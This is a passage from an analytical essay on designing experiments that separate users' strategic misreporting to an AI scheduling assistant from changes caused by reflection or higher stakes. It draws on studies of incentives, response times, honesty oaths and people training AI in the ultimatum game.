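People can also state higher ideals without trying to bind anyone, because they are choosing further ahead. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, had people choose films from a list that combined serious titles such as *Schindler's List* with lighter ones. More than half picked something light for the same day, but only about three or four in ten did so for a later day. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, similarly found that the longer an online grocer's customers had to wait for delivery, the more of their order went to foods like vegetables and the less to foods like ice cream.

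Assistants with more leverage may well ask for decisions earlier. One with little leverage might suggest a workout and let the user decide that afternoon, while one with a lot might fill next month's calendar from what she says today. Users would give the second assistant more ambitious answers even if nobody was exaggerating. To isolate the effect of leverage, an experimenter has to ask users of both assistants about the same week, equally far in advance.

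Designers have good reasons to give such ideals some weight. In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders that targeted either what people preferred or what they wanted to prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 people, the recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. If such systems become common, users will learn that their stated ideals determine what they see. Someone who named documentaries because it sounded good might then ask for fewer, while someone who knows she skips half of them might ask for more.

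### When both kinds of user are in the sample

The two exercise examples show how an average can stay the same while every user's answer changes. Suppose that for every three users who like saying five but want three, five users want five and know they will cancel some sessions. All of them now exercise two hours a week.

| Chance that the report counts | User who wants three hours asks for | User who expects to cancel asks for | Average gap |
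|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The average gap stays within four minutes of three hours at every chance. An experimenter who accepted the test's two premises would conclude that these users were sincere and that leverage had no effect on them. If there were more users of the first type, the gap would fall as the chance rose, and he might conclude that nobody was trying to influence the assistant, whereas more of the second type would make it rise, and he might accuse them of manipulating the assistant. If he added employees who exaggerate to get more than they need, the gap could still fall, stay flat or rise, depending on how many he added.

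Looking at the spread of answers as well as the average would help. In this example, the standard deviation of the requests grows from zero to about an hour as the chance rises from zero to one. Real users' requests would differ even at zero, so he would have to look for an increase in the spread. Asking each person at both levels of leverage would show who raises her request and who lowers it, but it could suggest to people that their two answers should differ. Chen and Schonger gave each participant only one probability for this reason.

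## Higher stakes, more careful thought, and designs that tell them from misreporting

A user who says five hours without much thought may reconsider and say three if the assistant will book whatever she says. The gap between what she says and what she does then shrinks by two hours, which would hide another participant's two-hour exaggeration in the experiment's average.

Thinking more carefully can also raise the number a person reports. Another user says three hours because that is what she did last week. When she has a reason to think about it, she remembers that she wanted to run a half marathon in the spring, and says five. Her second answer reflects what she wants better than her first, but in the data she looks the same as someone who exaggerates to keep her mornings free.

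Both changes belong to *e*(λ), the part of the gap that varies with leverage for reasons other than steering. How much trouble they cause depends on whether higher stakes make people think harder and whether thinking harder changes what people say.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) ran an unusually strong test of higher stakes. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget can pay for very large incentives. Each student answered two questions for no reward, then two questions of a different kind for a possible bonus. The bonus was about $1.30 for some students and $130 for others, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

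All the questions had correct answers that people tend to miss. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but 10 comes to mind first. In another, people had to estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The chance is about 8% because the disease is rare at her age, but most people guess far higher.

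Students spent 39% longer on the questions when the bonus was $130 than when it was $1.30, but their answers barely improved. Correct answers to bat-and-ball questions rose from 38% to 48%, and none of the other tasks showed a clear change. Even at the highest stakes, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. Within each group, an extra minute was associated with only about a one-point increase in the chance of a right answer. Enke and colleagues think many students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more effort alone doesn't provide.

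The small bonus made no difference to how long students took compared with no bonus. Students always did the unrewarded questions first, so practice could have hidden a small increase, but the result is mildly reassuring for a leverage test. If the assistant's decisions matter to people about as much as a typical laboratory payment, giving their reports more influence may not make them think much harder. Experimenters should probably worry more when a report can commit someone to a year of classes. Experimenters may also expect too much from incentives in general. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to raise performance by a quarter and the large one to raise it by another quarter.

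In one of the tasks, students compared an unknown quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with a number that depended on the last digit of their phone number, and then estimated the quantity. Each extra point in the arbitrary number raised their estimates by about half a point, and the effect was just as strong when they were offered $130. A user who sees a slider already set at five hours may also answer closer to five, however much she cares about the result. If the high-leverage version of an assistant also starts its slider at a different value, more careful thought won't remove the resulting difference in answers.

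Questions about preferences have no answer key, so these results only partly apply to them. Asking someone how much exercise she wants is perhaps closest to the bat-and-ball question, because she can easily catch a quick wrong answer by checking it against her calendar. Enke and colleagues also cite experiments in which high stakes did change choices that depend on preferences. For instance, people in the ultimatum game became more willing to accept low offers when the sums were large. More thought may have contributed, but rejecting an unfair share of a large sum also means giving up more money. Similarly, a user who says she wants five hours of exercise only because she likes the sound of it has more to lose when an AI acts on her answer.

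### Changing one's mind within a minute

Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle found a way to track how people's choices change as they think, while the choices' influence on the outcome stays the same. The version published as *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 647 people who played a series of games. In each game, they decided whether to give up $1 so that another participant would receive an amount that ranged from $0 to $10. Most had 60 seconds for each decision and could change their answer as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and carried out the answer selected at that moment. If no answer was selected, both people got nothing.

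This gave participants a reason to enter their first impulse quickly and to replace it as soon as they changed their minds. Each second was equally likely to count, so an answer had as much influence at second 5 as at second 50. Differences in influence therefore can't explain any change in answers over the minute.

In any one game, between 15% and 23% of people changed their answer at least once. Whether people became more or less generous depended on how much good the dollar would do. When one person decided alone, people became less generous over the minute if the other would receive 50 cents or nothing, and more generous if the other would receive $3 or more. The researchers estimate that the share who gave rose by about 8 percentage points when $1 became $10 and fell by about 3 when it became nothing. People who changed their minds settled on their last answer after about 25 seconds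 on average, roughly 20 seconds after their first.

The first answers were probably not random clicks that people corrected once they had read the question, because they already depended heavily on what the other person stood to gain. About 15% gave when the gift was wasteful, and more than 60% did when it turned $1 into $10. First answers also came no faster than answers from people who were under no time pressure. In another version, participants did the same arithmetic but moved money between two accounts of their own, so no other person was involved. The researchers conclude from this version that trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern, and that people came to care more about doing good efficiently.

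Earlier experiments had often used a game in which both players decide at once and $1 given becomes $2. Kessler and colleagues also found that people grow more selfish over the minute in that game, but they found that people grow more generous when giving does enough good. A leverage test could go wrong in the same way if it used only one kind of request. Reflection may lower most people's requests for 6 a.m. spin classes but raise their requests for walks with a friend, so testing one would show little about how reflection affects the other.

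These effects were modest, and most people kept their first answer in most games. Longer delays have given mixed results. Kessler and colleagues cite one study in which a full day to think did not change how generous people were, and another in which a few minutes to cool down made people less likely to reject offers in the ultimatum game.

### Do people deliberate when they train an AI?

People who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even when they would never face that AI themselves. Treiman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these people changed their behavior to instill routines they wanted in the AI. That implies some deliberation, but in WashU's account, Kool acknowledged that they might not have been thinking ahead.

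The three experiments in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025) address this by changing what the AI would learn to do. Participants again responded to offers, but some heard that they would train an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session. A selfish participant who expected the AI to answer her own proposals should accept every offer, because she would collect the money immediately and teach the AI to accept the low offers she planned to make later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, even though this lost them money in both sessions. In the earlier experiments, rejecting such offers could have earned them more later.

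That is good evidence against self-interested steering, because the behavior persisted after its payoff changed sign. The researchers also infer that people relied more on intuition when they trained the AI. This inference is weaker because it assumes that thinking leads people to self-interest, and someone could also think it over and decide that an AI ought to refuse unfair deals.

Psychologists also disagree about whether rejecting an unfair offer is a gut reaction. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reports that more reflective people accept more unfair offers. It cites studies in which Buddhist meditators and people who had taken a tranquilizer accepted such offers more often than others did. *Fairness requires deliberation* takes the opposite view, based on an experiment in which 51 Duke students decided either quickly, from gut feeling, or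 after taking their time.

Both could be partly right, because the answer may depend on how unfair the offer is. *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) made people wait between 1 and 15 seconds before they could respond. People quickly rejected a 90–10 split. They accepted a 60–40 split when they could answer at once but tended to reject it after a longer wait. In one of the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who trained an AI rejected more offers of $4 out of $10, a 60–40 split. If Ferguson's pattern holds there, those extra rejections suggest that people thought more about their choices, but the extra rejections of the worst offers could have come from either source.

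The presence of an AI may also change how people think. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants who thought their opponent in an ultimatum game was an AI made more economically rational decisions than those who thought it was human. Treiman and colleagues detected no difference between offers from an AI and offers from a person, so the effect may depend on the setting. The possible effect is still a reason to have every group in a leverage test talk to the same assistant, including the group whose answers don't count.

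### What response times cannot show

If people take longer when leverage is high and their answers change, the longer response times don't by themselves show that reflection caused the change, because a slow answer can have several causes. A user who is sure she wants five hours answers at once, and so does one who is sure she wants two, while someone torn between three and four takes longer even if she is no more thoughtful. An experimenter can therefore make almost any kind of answer look like the fast one by choosing options that some people find easy and others find hard.

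Steering the assistant also takes time. A user who expects it to go only halfway toward what she asks for has to work out what to request, and someone tempted to lie may hesitate because lying bothers her.

Comparing people who answer quickly with people who answer slowly adds another difficulty. Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle (2017) point out in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, an earlier version of their paper, that selfish people might take longer than generous ones. Slow answers would then be more selfish even if no one changed her mind. Their minute-long design avoids this problem by following each person from her first answer to her last.

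Giving people the same time limit doesn't guarantee equal thought, either. Crosetto and Güth (2021) note that a limit such as ten seconds leaves one person enough time to reason and forces another to guess. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018) reports that a joint replication of 21 experiments failed to support the best-known claim from this kind of experiment, that people cooperate more under time pressure.

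### Making everyone reflect first

A more direct fix is to prompt some users to reflect, regardless of their leverage. The experimenter randomly assigns users to low or high leverage. Before they make a request, he asks half of each group to go through last month's calendar and write down what got in the way of exercise. The numbers below are invented.

| Average gap in hours | Low leverage | High leverage | Apparent effect of leverage |
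|---|---|---|---|
| Users answer as they like | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Everyone reflects first | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

High leverage seems to have widened the gap by 0.6 hours among users who answered as they liked and by 1.1 hours among those prompted to reflect first. One explanation is that high leverage had already made people reflect without the prompt. The prompt narrowed the gap by 0.8 hours at low leverage, where few people had reflected on their own, but by only 0.3 hours at high leverage, where many had. On this reading, strategic misreporting widened the gap by 1.1 hours and spontaneous reflection narrowed it by 0.5, leaving the 0.6-hour increase that the simpler experiment, without the prompt, would have found.

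This reading assumes that forced reflection makes users at both levels of leverage think equally hard, which it may not. If little depends on a user's answer, she may skim her calendar and write down the first excuse she thinks of. Suppose the low-leverage users would have had a gap of 0.9 hours if they had taken the exercise seriously. The effect of leverage at equal thought would then be 1.4 hours, so the design would have understated it. Asking for specific answers, such as which sessions she missed and why, would help more than making her wait, since extra time did so little for most of the Nairobi students' answers.

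The same four numbers also fit a different explanation. Perhaps leverage didn't make anyone reflect without the prompt, and the prompt removed 0.8 hours of wishful thinking from both groups. It might also have given the high-leverage users time to notice that asking for more would benefit them, raising their exaggeration from 0.6 hours to 1.1. Their gap would still be 2.6 hours without the prompt and 2.3 with it. The average gaps therefore can't show whether the prompt uncovered strategic exaggeration that was already there or created some of it.

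To limit this problem, the experimenter could have all users reflect on their month before telling them how much their answers will count. They would then reflect without a reason to plan a strategic answer. They could still plan one afterward, but having them answer soon after learning this would leave less time for it.

The design also needs many users. If the standard deviation of the gap across users is two hours, about 50 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the 1.1-hour effect among those who reflected. Showing that this effect is larger than the 0.6-hour effect found without reflection would take about 500 in each group.

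### Changing what a false report can gain

Instead of equalizing how carefully users think, an experimenter can change what a user gains by misreporting while keeping her reasons to think carefully the same. One way is to reverse whether a high report helps or hurts the user, as the soda and parking experiments tried to do. Suppose larger requests protect time for some employees and raise the gym's fee for others. Careful thought should affect both groups' requests in the same way and so cancel out when the groups are compared, while strategic answers should move the requests in opposite directions.

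The AI-training studies amount to a loose reversal, because the researchers ran the two sets of experiments at different times and did not randomly assign people between them.

Reversal can't tell some motives apart. A user who knows she will cancel some of her sessions will ask for extra hours when her answer books them, but has no reason to when it sets a fee. She will look strategic even though she wants only the exercise she says she wants. The two decisions must also matter about equally. If employees care a lot about their mornings and little about a gym fee, they will think harder in the first group, and the effect of reflection will no longer cancel out when the groups are compared.

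Another way to tell them apart is to switch to a strategyproof rule while keeping the stakes the same, as Puppe and Rollmann nearly did when they compared mean and median voting. For a single user who wants a particular number of hours, it would be enough if the assistant stopped giving her request a weight of one half and instead had a one-in-two chance each week of following it exactly. A sincere request leads to the same average number of hours either way. If her request falls after the switch, she was probably exaggerating to offset the half weight.

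This works only if she understands the rule, and explaining it may make her think more than she otherwise would, so both groups should get equally long explanations. The rule also doesn't stop people from asking for extra hours because they expect to cancel a few, or from misreporting when honesty gains them nothing, as happened in most of the votes under the scaled median.

In the third option, the assistant asks everyone the same question under the same conditions, and only then tells each user how much her answer will count and lets her revise it. Comparing each user's first and final answers controls for lasting differences between people, such as some being more ambitious than others.

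But revising also gives people a second chance to think. About a fifth of Kessler's participants changed their answer in a given game without learning anything new about its influence. The experimenter needs another group that revises without new information. If 20% of that group raise their requests and 35% of the high-leverage group do, only the extra 15 percentage points can be due to leverage. Even then, some people may have raised their requests because they thought harder once the answer mattered. And a user who has just said three hours may be embarrassed to say six a minute later, so the method probably detects less exaggeration than there would be if she answered only once.

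### Oaths, delays and checks

Asking people to promise honesty changes the cost of lying, *c*, rather than the gain. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) had people voluntarily sign a solemn oath to tell the truth, then gave them the chance to lie for money. The oath halved the number of falsehoods when the instructions also reminded people that "a lie is a lie," but had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral.

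An oath can also improve answers about what people want. Jacquemet, Joule and Luchini had bidders take one before auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no one gains by bidding more or less than the prize is worth to them. In some auctions, the experimenters assigned each bidder a value for the prize, so they knew what an honest bid was. In those auctions, the oath alone did better than every other design they tried, including those with real payments. When people bid to protect dolphins, the oath lowered some of the highest bids and replaced some zero bids, which people had used to opt out, with positive amounts. The researchers attribute the effect to a stronger willingness to tell the truth.

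An experimenter who looked only at the average bid for the dolphins could have missed much of this, because the two changes move the average in opposite directions. The auction is already strategyproof, meaning bidders can't gain by lying, so the oath must have corrected something else, such as carelessness or the habit of entering zero to avoid the question.

In laboratory games about declaring income for tax, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, found that an oath reduced the number of partial liars but left the number of chronic liars unchanged. An exaggeration that persists under oath may therefore come from the most determined exaggerators, so its persistence doesn't show that it is sincere.

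A more serious problem for the leverage test is that oaths also slow people down. In every version of the experiment in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, people took significantly longer to decide whether to lie after signing an oath. They may have felt torn about lying, or they may have read the question more carefully. If an oath shrinks the gap, part of the change could therefore come from more careful thought.

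Using the oath at both levels of leverage would help tell misreporting from more careful thought. If the oath doubles *c* in the formula *kw*/*c*, it halves the misreport. Someone who exaggerates by 0.2 hours at low leverage and 1.2 at high leverage would then exaggerate by 0.1 and 0.6 hours, so the oath has a larger effect where leverage is high. If the oath instead works by making people think, it should have a larger effect where leverage is low, since people have thought least there, as in the invented example above. An effect that grows with leverage is therefore a sign of strategic misreporting. The sign would be less clear if people under high leverage were mostly chronic liars, whose answers the oath doesn't change.

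Surveys can also give respondents extra time, for example by letting them keep a question overnight. This should reduce snap answers and let people consult a calendar or a partner. It is a milder form of forced reflection and has the same weakness, because people can also use the night to work out which answer benefits them most. They can choose whether to use the time, and those with more at stake will probably use more of it.

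Checking claims works well for facts. An employee who says she needs Tuesday mornings for physiotherapy can show the appointment. The assistant can't check how many hours of exercise she wants, only what she does afterward, say by cutting next month's hours if she misses sessions. But that would penalize a user with weak will for missing sessions she sincerely wanted, and spare an employee who exaggerated to avoid meetings, if she turns up at the gym every time, as she may. Fear of a check can also grow with the stakes, as it seems to have done in the die game, and that would flatten the increase the experimenter hopes to see.

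### Predictions for each motive

The next table applies these designs to four users of the scheduling assistant, who each exercise two hours a week. The first answers without much thought. The second wants three hours but would say five because it sounds good. The third wants five hours and expects to cancel some of what the assistant books. The fourth wants as many protected hours as she can get. The cells show what happens to each user's request.

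| Design | Little thought | Likes the sound of five | Expects to cancel | Wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise leverage | Moves either way | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Raise leverage after everyone has reflected | Stays the same | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Book hours for one group, set a gym fee for another | Same in both groups | Falls in both groups | Higher when it books hours | High when it books hours, low when it sets the fee |
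| Switch to a strategyproof rule | Stays the same | May still say five | Still asks for extra | Loses her reason to exaggerate |
| Reveal leverage after a first report | May move either way | Falls | Rises | Rises, unless she is embarrassed to change |
| Add an oath | May move either way | Hard to predict | Falls if the question is how much exercise she wants | Falls, unless she is a chronic liar |
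| Penalize missed sessions | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls only if she would skip them |

A user who wants five hours, has thought about it and doesn't pad her request would give the same answer in every row except the last, where the penalty might make her more cautious.

The users in the last two columns are the hardest to tell apart because both ask for more as leverage rises, whether or not they reflect. The gym fee separates them only if the person who expects to cancel doesn't mind paying more, because anyone who wants a cheap gym will understate. Sessions that users can't cancel on the day would separate them better, because only the third user, who expects to cancel, would stop asking for extra hours.
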